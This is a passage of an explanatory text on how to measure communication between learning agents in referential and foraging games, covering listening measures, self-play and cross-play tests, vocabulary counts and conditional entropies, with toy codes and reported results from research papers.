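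Two agents played matrix games, in which each agent has a table giving its reward for every combination of their actions. Their interests only partly overlapped. Each agent had two, four or eight actions and a slightly larger set of symbols. In each round, both agents saw both tables, exchanged one symbol each and then acted at the same time. When the rewards stayed the same from round to round, no communication developed. The experimenters then drew new random rewards for every round, which made the other agent's action harder to predict.

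The agents now seemed to communicate. Their speaker consistency, which is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action, was 0.202 with two actions, against 0.001 for random messages. (Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.) But speaker consistency hardly changed when the experimenters replaced every message with a random one before delivery, so that nothing an agent wrote could affect its partner.

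| Speaker consistency | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Random messages delivered | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate network for messages | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The last two rows explain the effect. Each agent chose its action and its message from the same internal layers. For the agent to act well, those layers had to sort situations by the best action, so even an untrained message output reflected some of that sorting. When a separate network produced the messages, most of the correlation disappeared.

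The partner had little need for the messages, because it could already see both reward tables. A classifier predicted an agent's action about as well without the message as with it. Rewards were also nearly the same whether the messages were real or random (1.43 and 1.42 with two actions).

Lowe and colleagues propose detecting listening directly with a measure called the causal influence of communication. It works as follows for one partner's next action.

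1. Fix a single game, including everything the receiver can see apart from the message.
2. Give the receiver each possible message in turn and record how likely it is to take each action.
3. Weight each message by how likely the sender is to send it in that game, and compute the mutual information between message and action.
4. Average the result over many games.

In the matrix games, the average was barely above the value for a message with no effect. With two actions, 89 per cent of games came within 2 per cent of that minimum, and with eight actions 99.9 per cent did. (The published minimum is the natural logarithm of the number of symbols, where a mutual information would normally be 0, so only the excess is informative. It was about 0.02 with two actions.)

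Holding the game fixed matters because a good listener may respond to the same message differently in different situations. Suppose one agent always announces its action truthfully and the other always chooses the best action in response. The best action depends on the rewards, which are random, so over many games the message and the response look unrelated. A referential game has the same problem if the analyst records the position of the chosen candidate, since the order changes every round.

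In the toy game, messages have a causal influence of 2 bits on a receiver that knows Code 1, because each of four equally likely messages leads to a different choice. The influence is 1 bit for a receiver that knows Code 3 and 0 for one that always picks the first candidate. But the measure doesn't depend on whether the choices are correct. If X reads its own messages, the influence is again 2 bits, although X gets most of them wrong.

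Lowe and colleagues accept task success as an adequate measure in referential games, because the agents can only send and interpret signals. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, likewise think the question of whether agents use their messages arises mainly in more complex environments. The other three measures can still mislead in a referential game, because they would be the same if the receiver ignored every message.

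In *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, Cope and Schoots (2021) call positive listening a relatively weak demand and add a stricter version. A single message that slightly alters behaviour satisfies the original definition.

Bouchacourt and Baroni pointed out that weighting messages by how often the sender uses them can understate their effect on the partner. Suppose an agent sends *u* 99 per cent of the time and *v* otherwise, and its partner always repeats what it receives. The message determines the reply completely, yet the mutual information is only 0.08 bits because the message almost never varies. Their alternative, Message Effect, compares the partner's response to the actual message with its average response to messages drawn with equal probability. For *u*, the result is 1 bit. Because this average includes messages the sender might never send,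 a high score shows that the partner would respond differently to different messages, but not that much information passes in practice.

Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, built the two properties into training. As *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting* (2023) explains, their method rewards a speaker for sending different messages about different observations and a listener for acting differently on different messages. Agents trained this way should score well on both properties, so an experimenter needs independent evidence, such as task performance, that the messages help.

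### Swapping the roles

If agent A always sent messages during training and agent B always received them, the experimenter can swap their roles. A failure is hard to interpret, because the agents may never have had a chance to learn their new roles. X and Y would pass this test, since each can read what the other writes.

In *Self-play for Data Efficient Language Acquisition*, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) tried the swap on agents that had practised both roles only when playing alone. After each round with its partner, each agent sent messages from its own speaking part to its own listening part. In one version of the game, the items had three attributes with ten possible values each, and every test item was a new combination.

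Accuracy was 96.7 per cent in the original roles and 96.3 per cent after the swap. Agents without the solo practice scored 21.1 per cent after a swap. But the agents with solo practice still did not use words in the same way, since a word that went with one set of attributes when A wrote it went with a different set when B wrote it.

In a variant of Code 4, two agents can succeed without ever writing the same message. One writes only the messages made of *a* and *b*, the other writes only those made of *c* and *d*, and both can read all eight. They would pass a role swap, and each would understand a copy of itself. They share a language if that means understanding the same messages, but not if it means producing them.

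Solo practice did not always transfer either. In a second version, the items were real-world things such as pelicans and forks, described by 597 yes-or-no attributes. Agents built from transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, scored 86.8 per cent before the swap and 86.2 per cent after it. The score for agents built from LSTMs, an older kind of network, fell from 78.2 to 34.5 per cent.

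### Pairing an agent with its own copy

An agent that speaks the language it understands should be able to play the game with a copy of itself, but X cannot. The table shows X's messages to Y and to its own copy.

| Target | X writes | Y picks | X's copy picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | aa | Red circle | Red circle |
| Red square | ab | Red square | Blue circle |
| Blue circle | ba | Blue circle | Blue square |
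| Blue square | bb | Blue square | Red square |

The copy recovers one object in four, the same as chance. It gets that one right only because Codes 1 and 2 happen to agree on *aa*. If the codes had disagreed on every object, the copy would have scored 0. A score well below chance is therefore a sign that the agent systematically misreads its own messages, rather than getting no information from them.

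In *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games* (Graesser, Cho and Kiela, 2019), two agents each saw half of an image, exchanged messages, and then each had to choose the right caption from ten. Pairs that had trained together did well, but when an agent was paired with a copy of itself, accuracy fell to chance, 10 per cent. In communities of three or more, agents did as well with copies of themselves as with one another.

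Training both agents in both roles is not enough to make them use the same language. Bouchacourt and Baroni assigned the fruit and the tools at random in every game, so their two agents had the same experience. The success rate still fell from about 97 per cent when the agents played each other to 67 per cent when an agent played a copy of itself. Agents reached 88.5 per cent without any messages, so knowledge of which tools are generally useful could explain why the copies did better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The result therefore does not show that the two agents' codes overlapped.

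The experimenters tested this by training a classifier to name the fruit from a conversation. When agent A had the fruit, the classifier was right 42 per cent of the time. When the agents changed places, the same classifier was right only 6.8 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing from how common each fruit was (6.4 per cent), so what it had learned about one agent's symbols did not apply to the other's.

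### Two remedies in a foraging game

Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured the problem and tested two remedies in *From Grunts to Grammar*, later retitled *From Grunts to Lexicons*. Their agents moved around a five-by-five grid that held two items with different scores. Each agent saw only one item's score, and the two had to pick up the more valuable item at the same time. They could not see each other, but each could send one of four symbols at every step. No agent shared any part of its network with another.

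The paper compares success with other agents and success with a copy. Its measure of interchangeability is the average success rate of agents with their own copies, divided by the average success rate with other agents:

IC = [average of SR(i, i)] / [average of SR(i, j) for i ≠ j],

where SR(i, j) is the success rate of agents *i* and *j* together. A value near 1 means that agents understand themselves as well as they understand others.

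Language similarity measures how closely two agents' messages match in the same situation. The paper first computes the edit distance between the two message sequences, which is the smallest number of symbols to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. It then scales this distance to lie between 0 and 1, subtracts it from 1, and averages the result over many episodes.

| Training | Language similarity | Success with others | Success with own copy | Interchangeability |
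|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, together only | 0.215 | 98.7% | 6.5% | 0.07 |
| Two agents, together and with themselves | 0.598 | 96.8% | 96.8% | 1.00 |
| Three agents, together only | 0.527 | 97.7% | 94.4% | 0.97 |

(The interchangeability values follow from the success rates in the table.)

Self-play and a larger population both worked as remedies. In self-play, an agent was sometimes paired with itself during training, which lowered its success with its partner by about two points. Adding one agent was enough to make the larger population work. Interchangeability stayed near 1 in larger groups of up to 15, while language similarity rose sharply from two agents to three and then levelled off.

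Language similarity is harder to interpret than interchangeability. Codes 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.5, close to the value for the three-agent population, yet X cannot understand itself. The two senders in the variant of Code 4 have a similarity of 0 but understand each other perfectly. In a second foraging game, where agents had to collect items in the order they appeared, three agents had a similarity of only 0.336 but succeeded 96.2 per cent of the time when paired with copies of themselves.

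Adding a third agent removes conflicting codes. Suppose Z joins X and Y and cannot tell who wrote a message. If X used Code 1 and Y used Code 2, *ab* would mean "red square" from X and "blue circle" from Y, and Z could not answer both correctly. The same reasoning applies to every pair in the group, so no two agents can use the same message to mean different things.

But this does not force the agents to speak alike. In the toy game, three agents could each use four messages that no other agent uses. Each would learn to read the others' messages but not its own. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues offer a proof that a population of three must converge to some degree, but they assume that an agent does worse the more a new partner's language differs from the one it knows. That assumption fails when a receiver has learned each partner's separate vocabulary. They also note that Kim and Oh earlier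 found less similar languages in larger populations, as listeners adapted to each speaker's own language. They suggest that experiment's fixed roles and centralised training may explain the difference.

Sharing parts of a network does not replace self-play. In *NeLLCom-X* (2024), each agent's speaking and listening parts used the same word representations, but the rest of the two parts could still change in different ways. The agents therefore needed self-play to keep understanding their own messages as their language changed.

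### Pairing with strangers

An agent can understand its own messages and still be unintelligible to agents outside its group. If one agent writes and reads in Code 1 and another in Code 2, each scores 100 per cent with a copy of itself, but they score 25 per cent together. Testing for portability therefore requires pairing agents from separate training runs, which is called cross-play.

Bullard, Kiela and colleagues explain why cross-play usually fails in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021). If a sender relabels its symbols and the receiver adjusts, the pair does exactly as well as before. The toy channel allows 16 × 15 × 14 × 13 = 43,680 codes that give each object its own message, and nothing in the game favours any of them. If two pairs each choose a code at random, a sender from one pair and a receiver from the other will do no better on average than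 guessing.

The paper's solution is to make some codes better than others. In its game, a sender communicates by moving, longer movements use more energy, and some meanings are more common than others. The best code uses low-energy movements for common meanings, and pairs trained separately can each discover this. Movements that use the same energy remain interchangeable, so pairs may still assign them different meanings. The paper's algorithm trains several pairs, finds the relabellings that turn one pair's code into another's, and trains new agents to succeed under all of them. It repeats this until agents do as well with unfamiliar partners as with the ones they trained with.

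This approach depends on costs and frequencies that all agents share, which ordinary referential games lack. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2023) paired agents trained with different random seeds or different methods, in two games that involved movement. Pairs trained with different methods did particularly badly. One method showed some promise with unfamiliar partners, but the paper describes its results as far from optimal.

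Agents that have never interacted can still share a language, because it can spread through other agents. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues arranged 15 agents in a ring and trained each one only with its two neighbours. With self-play, success and language similarity declined gradually with distance around the ring. Without self-play, an agent's messages could resemble those of a non-neighbour more than those of its own partners. We would expect this if an agent's two neighbours had to use similar messages for it to understand both, but nothing made the agent use those messages itself.

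Graesser and colleagues found a similar spread between communities. They trained two groups of ten agents separately, then let some members of each group play with members of the other. When games between the groups were twice as frequent as games within them, agents from different groups that had never played each other succeeded 65.6 per cent of the time after 200,000 plays. When games between the groups were half as frequent, the rate was 52.4 per cent. These agents learned a new common code through intermediaries, so the result shows that languages can merge, but it doesn't show that agents from separate groups understand each other at first contact.

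Kim (2026), in *Drawing with Strangers*, tested first contact between whole groups and reports the first clear success. The agents sent sketches, made of straight strokes, instead of symbols, and the receiver chose among ten pictures. The sender and receiver saw different pictures of the same kind of thing. Kim measured zero-shot mutual intelligibility, the average success rate across all pairs of a sender from one group and a receiver from another, without any joint training.

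The measure scores each direction separately, which matters for agents like X. A stranger that writes and reads in Code 1 would understand everything X writes, but X would understand only one in four of the stranger's messages. Averaging the two directions would give 62.5 per cent and hide the difference.

Larger groups produced sketches that outsiders understood better. To make the comparison fair, Kim trained every group until it reached the same accuracy among its own members. Sketches from larger groups varied more within each group but less between groups, and they looked more like the pictures they stood for. Giving individual agents larger networks brought no comparable improvement.

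Signals that resemble what they refer to give agents something in common before they interact, but arbitrary symbols do not. The result therefore does not show that larger groups would develop symbolic codes that outsiders could understand, and Kim notes that outsiders often cannot understand such codes. Although the groups trained separately, they also had the same network design and training procedure in common.

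## Counting the vocabulary and the messages in use

Active vocabulary can be the number of symbols the sender uses or, as Levy and colleagues report it, the share of the allowed symbols that the sender uses. Papers often also report the number of distinct messages, the average message length and the entropy of the messages, H(M).

### What to compare each count with

Active vocabulary depends on how many symbols the game allows (V), and message length depends on the longest message it allows (L). The number of distinct messages can be compared with both the number of possible messages and the number of distinct items.

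If every message has exactly L symbols from a vocabulary of V, there are V^L possible messages. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* uses messages 12 symbols long and a vocabulary of two, which gives 2^12 = 4,096 possible messages for 4,096 objects. Active vocabulary is almost useless here, because a sender can use both symbols whether it uses two different messages or all 4,096. If messages can be shorter than L, the shorter ones add to the total. Dagan, Hupkes and Bruni (2020), in *Co-evolution of language and agents in referential games*, allowed up to five symbols from a vocabulary of four, which gives 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,364 possible messages.

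Dagan and colleagues used images of a single object that varied in shape, colour, size and position on a grid, giving 162 combinations. Many images shared a combination and differed only in their exact pixels. Dagan and colleagues point out that a sender with more than 162 messages must be using several messages for images that are identical for the task. A sender with fewer than 162 messages must be using some of them for several combinations.

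A related measure, message distinctness, is the number of different messages in a batch of rounds divided by the size of the batch. *Internal and external pressures on language emergence* (Rodríguez Luna, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) used similar images in batches of 128 and reported a distinctness of 0.79 in the basic game. Because a random batch contains repeats, 128 draws include on average only about 89 of the 162 possible combinations, so a sender with exactly one message per combination would score about 0.69. The sender therefore had more messages than it needed. Rodríguez Luna and colleagues expected a score of 1 because there are more combinations than rounds in a batch. Compared with that figure, the sender appears to have too few messages.

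H(M) also reflects how often the sender uses each message, because each message's share of the rounds is used as its probability. For a given number of distinct messages, H(M) is highest when all are equally common. It also depends on sample size, because the entropy measured from 1,000 recorded messages cannot exceed log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits.

Sample size affects active vocabulary too, because a longer recording contains more rare symbols. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* reduces this problem by counting only the symbols that make up 95 per cent of what the agents send.

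### The four toy codes

Here are the counts for the toy codes when the four objects are equally common. The last row shows how much information the message carries about the object.

| | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 | Code 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active vocabulary | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Distinct messages | 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Message length | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| H(M) | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit | 3 bits |
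| Information about the object | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |

Active vocabulary is the same size for the first three codes, even though Code 3 does not distinguish circles from squares. It is twice as large for Code 4, which conveys no more information than Code 1. The count therefore does not reveal the ambiguity of Code 3 or the redundancy of Code 4.

The number of messages and H(M) are more informative, but only to someone who knows there are four objects. Code 3 has too few messages to give each object its own, and Code 4 has more than it needs. The extra bit of entropy in Code 4 comes from the sender choosing randomly between two synonyms.

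Ambiguity and redundancy can also cancel out. Suppose a sender writes *aa* or *ab* at random for anything red, and *ba* or *bb* at random for anything blue. This code has two active symbols, four messages and an H(M) of 2 bits, like Code 1, but it conveys only the colour. Distinguishing it from Code 1 requires the conditional entropies.

### When a few messages are enough

A small vocabulary is a problem only if the receiver needs more information than it gets. If the receiver could already see the target's shape, Code 3 would identify every object with two messages, and a larger vocabulary would not help.

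*Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* turns this idea into a pair of bounds. If the sender always writes the same message for the same input, then

H(sender's input) ≥ H(M) ≥ H(correct answer | receiver's input).

The upper bound holds because the messages cannot vary more than the inputs that determine them. The lower bound holds for successful agents because the message has to supply whatever the receiver cannot work out from its own input. Agents can succeed with any message entropy between the bounds, so the bounds alone don't determine which value trained agents reach.

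The paper tested this with two games, each with a vocabulary of 1,024 symbols and one symbol per message. In Guess Number, the sender saw an 8-bit number (from 0 to 255), and the receiver saw the last *k* bits of it and had to output the whole number. The sender could send all 8 bits, but the receiver needed only the 8 − *k* bits it hadn't seen.

In the Image Classification game, the sender saw two handwritten digits side by side and the receiver had to name the pair's class. The experimenters sorted the hundred possible pairs into between 2 and 100 equal classes, so the minimum message entropy needed to identify the class ranged from 1 bit to about 6.6 bits. The vocabulary allowed up to 10 bits.

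In both games, H(M) stayed close to the minimum and rose as the receiver needed more information. The result held in Guess Number for three training methods, two of which included a term that rewards the sender for more varied output. Larger vocabularies made little difference. Messages of several symbols followed the same trend, but their entropy was further above the minimum when more messages were possible.

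The experimenters analysed only successful runs, in which the agents could hardly have sent less than the minimum needed to succeed. The main finding is therefore that they sent so little more than that.

The one exception was when the receiver could see all 8 bits. The minimum was then 0, but the messages still carried considerable information about the number. Shuffling the messages did not affect performance, so the receiver was ignoring them, and without communication there was no pressure to lower their entropy.

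The message entropy, H(M), fell during training when it began above the minimum and rose when it began below it. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of coordination, since the receiver has to learn every additional message the sender uses. Failed runs ended with entropy both higher and lower than successful ones, so a low H(M) alone does not indicate success.

This tendency may also explain why Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents compared low-level properties of photographs. Naming one of about 500 kinds of thing takes about 9 bits, but saying which of two pictures is brighter takes only 1 bit. Agents will probably not develop the richer code unless the game requires it.

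A tight channel can also keep agents from memorising false labels. In one test, experimenters gave half the training images random labels. Agents trained with messages closer to discrete symbols did not memorise the false labels and remained accurate on new images, while agents with a looser channel memorised them and lost accuracy.

### The effect of training settings

Entropy can also change for reasons unrelated to what the receiver needs. *Mathematically Modeling the Lexicon Entropy of Emergent Language* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2022) proposes a simple model in which each use of a symbol makes its future use more likely. The model predicts whether entropy will rise or fall with each of five training settings.

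They compared these predictions with neural networks in four environments. In the first, the agents got the full reward whatever they did. In the other three, the receiver had to reconstruct a number, pick a target from among distractors, or move to the centre of a circle. The table gives the rank correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, between each setting and the entropy of the symbols.

| Environment | Longer training | More symbols allowed | Higher learning rate | More rounds per update | Higher temperature |
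|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rewarded | −0.81 | +0.12 | −0.74 | +0.07 | +0.58 |
| Reconstruction | −0.17 | +0.93 | −0.35 | +0.84 | +0.68 |
| Choosing a target | −0.49 | +0.15 | −0.16 | +0.30 | +0.49 |
| Navigation | −0.81 | +0.36 | −0.84 | +0.20 | +0.68 |

(Temperature controls how far training blurs the symbols together.)

The model correctly predicted the direction of the relation in all 20 cases, but the relation's strength varied widely. Allowing more symbols affected entropy strongly in the reconstruction game and weakly in the game with distractors. The relation's shape varied too. In the reconstruction game, longer training first lowered entropy and then raised it, so an experimenter could find either trend by choosing when to stop training.

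The agents in the first row had no need to communicate, yet their entropy also fell during training. A falling H(M) is therefore weak evidence that agents are becoming more efficient, unless their accuracy shows that the messages still carry the information the receiver needs.

### Penalising a large vocabulary

To discourage agents from using more symbols than they need, Rodríguez Luna and colleagues added a penalty that was lower when the sender assigned a high probability to each symbol it chose. The penalty favoured a small set of symbols and, because the end of a message counts as a symbol, shorter messages. The sender had 25 symbols available, and the receiver chose among four images.

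| Basic game | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99% | 98% |
| Active symbols | 20.7 | 13.0 |
| Average message length | 11.0 | 6.1 |
| Accuracy on held-out objects | 60% | 40% |
| Colour recovered from the message | 84% | 45% |
| Size recovered from the message | 86% | 60% |
| Row recovered from the message | 98% | 93% |

The penalty removed only unneeded symbols, judging by the first three rows. Without it, every message had the maximum length, so a message's length gave no information about its content. Rodríguez Luna and colleagues conclude that the original agents used more symbols than they needed.

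The remaining rows show a drawback of the penalty. For the last three rows, the experimenters trained a classifier to recover each property from the messages. With the penalty, the classifier could barely recover colour or size (guessing would give 33 and 50 per cent), but it still recovered the object's position. The penalty also lowered accuracy on kinds of object the agents had not seen in training, such as red triangles, although accuracy stayed above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

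Ordinary accuracy could hide this loss because the distractors were random. A sender that named only the object's position would let the receiver pick the right image about 85 per cent of the time. The penalised agents reached 98 per cent, so they must have conveyed more information than that, but they needed only a little more.

The penalty's effect on accuracy with held-out objects varied between games. When the two agents saw the object in different positions, the number of active symbols fell from 12.3 to 5.3, while accuracy on held-out objects rose slightly, from 33 to 36 per cent. When they saw it at different brightness levels, accuracy on held-out objects fell from 71 to 33 per cent. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and Rodríguez Luna and colleagues write that they do not yet understand the interaction.

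### Vocabulary in a population

In a population, a large vocabulary can also result from agents using different words for the same thing. If ten agents each have their own word for an object, their pooled vocabulary contains ten words for it, even though each agent uses only one.

*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* provides evidence of this from populations of ten agents with 100 symbols. The agents referred to photographs of faces, with ten candidates in each round. In some populations, listeners were also trained to imitate the speaker's choice of symbol.

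| Training | Success | Chance that two agents use the same symbol | Symbols covering 95% of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| With imitation | 97.4% | 82.7% | 35.9 |
| Without imitation | 98.6% | 68.4% | 76.6 |

Without imitation, the agents used more than twice as many symbols but succeeded in about one more round per hundred. Disagreement probably explains many of the extra symbols, although some may have marked finer distinctions.

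A smaller vocabulary should help newcomers learn a language. In a separate experiment with colours, a new listener needed about 10,000 interactions to reach 95 per cent success in populations trained without imitation, and fewer than 5,000 where imitation was strongest. With imitation, newcomers had fewer symbols to learn and also heard them used more consistently, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of vocabulary size.

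A small vocabulary can also be a sign of failure. When speakers chose symbols without considering the other candidates, a population describing everyday scenes used only 9.7 symbols and succeeded in 9.7 per cent of rounds, about the same as guessing.

### Translation and transfer to human language

Levy and colleagues examined whether vocabulary affects how easily a code can be translated into English. Each message had six symbols from a vocabulary of 64. The translation system learned from messages and English captions that were not paired with each other. The BLEU score below measures how much the translations overlap with human captions, and higher is better.

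| Distractors in training | Active vocabulary | H(M) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same category | 56% | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| Different categories | 66% | 7.7 | 9.2 |
| Random | 68% | 7.8 | 6.9 |
| Same broad category | 73% | 9.3 | 6.1 |
| Untrained agents | 100% | 14.3 | 0.07 |

The trained code with the largest vocabulary and highest entropy was the hardest to translate. Levy and colleagues suggest that both properties may make translation harder, but the evidence for this is weak. The code with the smallest vocabulary was not the easiest to translate, and across the four trained games the correlation between average vocabulary use and BLEU was only about −0.35. The vocabulary figures also varied considerably between runs of the same game.

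The untrained agents used every symbol and had by far the highest entropy, but their messages were almost useless to both the receiver and the translation system.

Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, found that high-entropy messages prepared a language model better for human language. They trained a small model on messages from a referential game, trained it further on a limited amount of human text, and then measured its error in predicting such text. Lower error indicated better preparation.

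Across 411 runs with randomly chosen settings, the correlation between symbol entropy and error was −0.57, so codes with higher entropy tended to transfer better. Codes with low entropy rarely transferred well, but high entropy did not guarantee good transfer. Searching for settings that maximised entropy produced codes that transferred worse than those found by searching directly for good transfer.

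The best codes used about 1,000 of roughly 10,000 allowed symbols. That is only about 10 per cent of the symbols available, but far more than most earlier systems in a survey used. Only one of the eight surveyed systems used more than 70.

### Why papers disagree about high counts

Part of the disagreement comes from different goals. A newcomer learns a language more easily if it has fewer symbols, but a language model that will later read human text benefits from practice on varied material. Peters and colleagues therefore accept that a large active vocabulary can indicate either a more complex language or a more redundant one.

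The papers also calculate entropy for different units. *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* uses whole messages, while Boldt and Mortensen's 2025 study uses individual symbols. The choice can change the result. Codes 1 and 3 both use *a* and *b* equally often, so each has a symbol entropy of 1 bit, but message entropy is 2 bits for Code 1 and 1 bit for Code 3.

Finally, the tasks require different amounts of information, so the same entropy can be excessive in one game and inadequate in another. Guess Number never needs more than 8 bits. In the 2025 study, the best run used objects with 11 attributes and six possible values for each, so a full description of an object takes about 28 bits. The receiver could manage with less because it only had to tell the object apart from 23 distractors, but a code of a few bits would have left out most of the object's description.

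## Computing the conditional entropy of concepts and messages

The conditional entropies can distinguish codes with the same message counts and H(M), because they also depend on what each message was about.

### From recorded rounds to a table

The calculation has four steps.

1. Choose the concepts and label every target with one of them. In the toy example, the concepts are the four objects.
2. Record many rounds for each concept, noting the concept and the message each time.
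3. Count how often each pair occurs and divide by the number of rounds. This gives a table of joint frequencies, with a row for each concept and a column for each message.
4. Compute the entropies from the table.

Here is the table for Code 3, which names only the colour.

| | aa | bb | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Red square | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Blue circle | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
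| Blue square | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Total | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Two messages share a column only if they match exactly, so a 20-symbol message with one stray symbol counts as a completely different message. Mu and Goodman point out that stray symbols become more likely as the vocabulary and message length grow, so some of the extra entropy measured on a larger channel probably comes from these errors.

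H(M|C) also depends on how the sender picks its symbols. A trained network assigns a probability to each symbol, and the experimenter can either sample from these probabilities or always take the most likely symbol. If a sender of Code 4 slightly preferred the messages made of *a* and *b*, always taking the most likely symbol would hide its synonyms and make the code look like Code 1. A sender that sees only the target and always takes the most likely symbol writes the same message whenever it gets the same input, so if each concept is a single input, H(M|C) is 0 for any code. H(M|C) is informative only if the sender samples its symbols or the inputs vary within a concept, as different photographs of red triangles do.

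### The two formulas

Write p(c, m) for an entry in the table, p(c) for its row total and p(m) for its column total. The conditional entropies are

H(M|C) = −Σ p(c, m) log₂ [p(c, m) / p(c)]

H(C|M) = −Σ p(c, m) log₂ [p(c, m) / p(m)],

where the sums run over all the cells that are not empty. The only difference is whether one divides each entry by its row total or its column total.

In Code 3, each of the four filled cells holds 1/4. Dividing by the row total of 1/4 gives 1, whose logarithm is 0, so H(M|C) is 0. Dividing by the column total of 1/2 gives 1/2, whose logarithm is −1. Each of the four cells contributes 1/4 × 1, so H(C|M) is 1 bit. This is the uncertainty about the shape, which the message leaves out.

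Code 4 has eight filled cells, each holding 1/8. Each row totals 1/4, so dividing a filled cell by its row total gives 1/2, and H(M|C) is 1 bit. Each column totals 1/8, so dividing a filled cell by its column total gives 1, and H(C|M) is 0.

If H(M|C) is 0, each row has only one filled cell, so the sender always writes the same message for a given concept. If H(C|M) is 0, each column has only one filled cell, so no message stands for more than one concept. Concepts and messages match one-to-one only if both are 0.

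The two quantities are linked by the mutual information, which measures how much the message reveals about the concept:

I(M;C) = H(M) − H(M|C) = H(C) − H(C|M).

The left side is the total variety in the messages minus the part that comes from choosing among synonyms. The right side is the uncertainty about the concept before the message arrives minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The two sides are equal, so computing both checks the calculation. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) explains that the mutual information is 0 if the sender uses the same message for every meaning, and reaches its maximum, H(C), if each meaning has a distinct message.

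### The toy codes

The table adds two senders to the four codes. The mixed sender, from the discussion of message counts, picks at random between *aa* and *ab* for red and between *ba* and *bb* for blue. The constant sender always writes *aa*. H(C) is 2 bits in every case because the four objects are equally common.

| | H(M) | H(M\|C) | H(C\|M) | I(M;C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code 1 (compositional) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
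| Code 2 (scrambled) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Code 3 (colour only) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Code 4 (synonyms) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Mixed sender | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Constant sender | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Judged by H(M|C) alone, Code 3 is as good as Code 1, and Code 4 is the worst of the four, although a receiver that knows Code 4 never fails. The constant sender also gets a perfect 0 because it sends the same message for every concept. H(C|M) reflects the ambiguity of Code 3 and the constant sender's lack of information, but not the synonyms in Code 4.

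The mixed sender matches Code 1 on H(M), but its conditional entropies reveal 1 bit of synonymy and 1 bit of ambiguity.

Synonymy should be a more common fault than ambiguity in trained agents. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) explains that training penalises ambiguity, because it causes errors, but not encodings that are merely inefficient.

The entropies do not depend on which concepts share a message or on how the messages are spelled. Code 1 therefore has the same entropies as Code 2, and Code 3 has the same entropies as the crossed code, in which each message covers two objects that share neither colour nor shape.

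The results depend on the choice of concepts. Suppose the analyst groups the objects by colour into two concepts, red and blue. H(M|C) and H(C|M) are now both 0 for Code 3, as they would be for a perfect code. Code 1 has an H(M|C) of 1 bit, because *aa* and *ab* both count as messages for "red". These messages look like synonyms only because the table no longer records shape, which the second symbol gives.

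### Names, directions and units

Papers use similar names for different quantities. Mu and Goodman report H(M|C), which they describe as measuring how systematic a language is in one direction only. Samiei and Soleymani Baghshah report H(C|M). Lower is better in both papers, but Code 4 would score badly on H(M|C) and perfectly on H(C|M).

The earlier paper that Samiei and Soleymani Baghshah cite for their measure conditions in the opposite direction. In *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication*, Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022) define the "entropy" of a speaker's language as the average of −log π(m|v), where π(m|v) is the probability that the speaker writes message *m* for object *v*. If each object is its own concept, this is H(M|C), the entropy of messages given concepts. Rita and colleagues say that a high value means the speaker uses synonyms. They plot the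 negative of the entropy, so higher is better in their graphs.

The meaning of "synonymy" also varies between papers. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* uses it for the entropy of the forms for a given meaning, and "polysemy" for the entropy of the meanings for a given form. These forms are morphemes, the smallest meaningful pieces of a message, rather than whole messages.

*Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) also works with parts of messages. For each part of a meaning, such as "red", it computes the entropy of the symbols in each position, then divides the lowest of these entropies by the entropy of an even choice among all the symbols. The result is the synonymy of that part. In Code 1, "red" has a synonymy of 0 because the first symbol is always *a*. In Code 2, the messages for red objects are *aa* and *bb*, so each position has an entropy of 1 bit out of a possible 2,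 and the synonymy of "red" is 1/2. This value reflects the scrambling in Code 2, since every object there has exactly one message and H(M|C) is 0.

The notation can also be misleading. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* uses C for "complexity", its term for the mutual information between objects and messages.

Readers can tell which quantity a paper reports only from its formula, and the base of the logarithm determines the unit. Base-2 logarithms give bits, and natural logarithms give nats. One bit is about 0.69 nats, so the H(C|M) of Code 3 could be reported as 1 or 0.69. The difference matters more for larger values. An uncertainty of 1.4 bits is equivalent to choosing among about 2.6 equally likely concepts, and 1.4 nats to choosing among about 4.1. Samiei and Soleymani Baghshah's definition gives no formula, unit or base, and Rita and colleagues' formula has a logarithm without a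 base. Readers can still work out the unit if a paper also reports the entropy of a known number of equally common items, which for four items is 2 in bits and 1.39 in nats.

### Scores between 0 and 1

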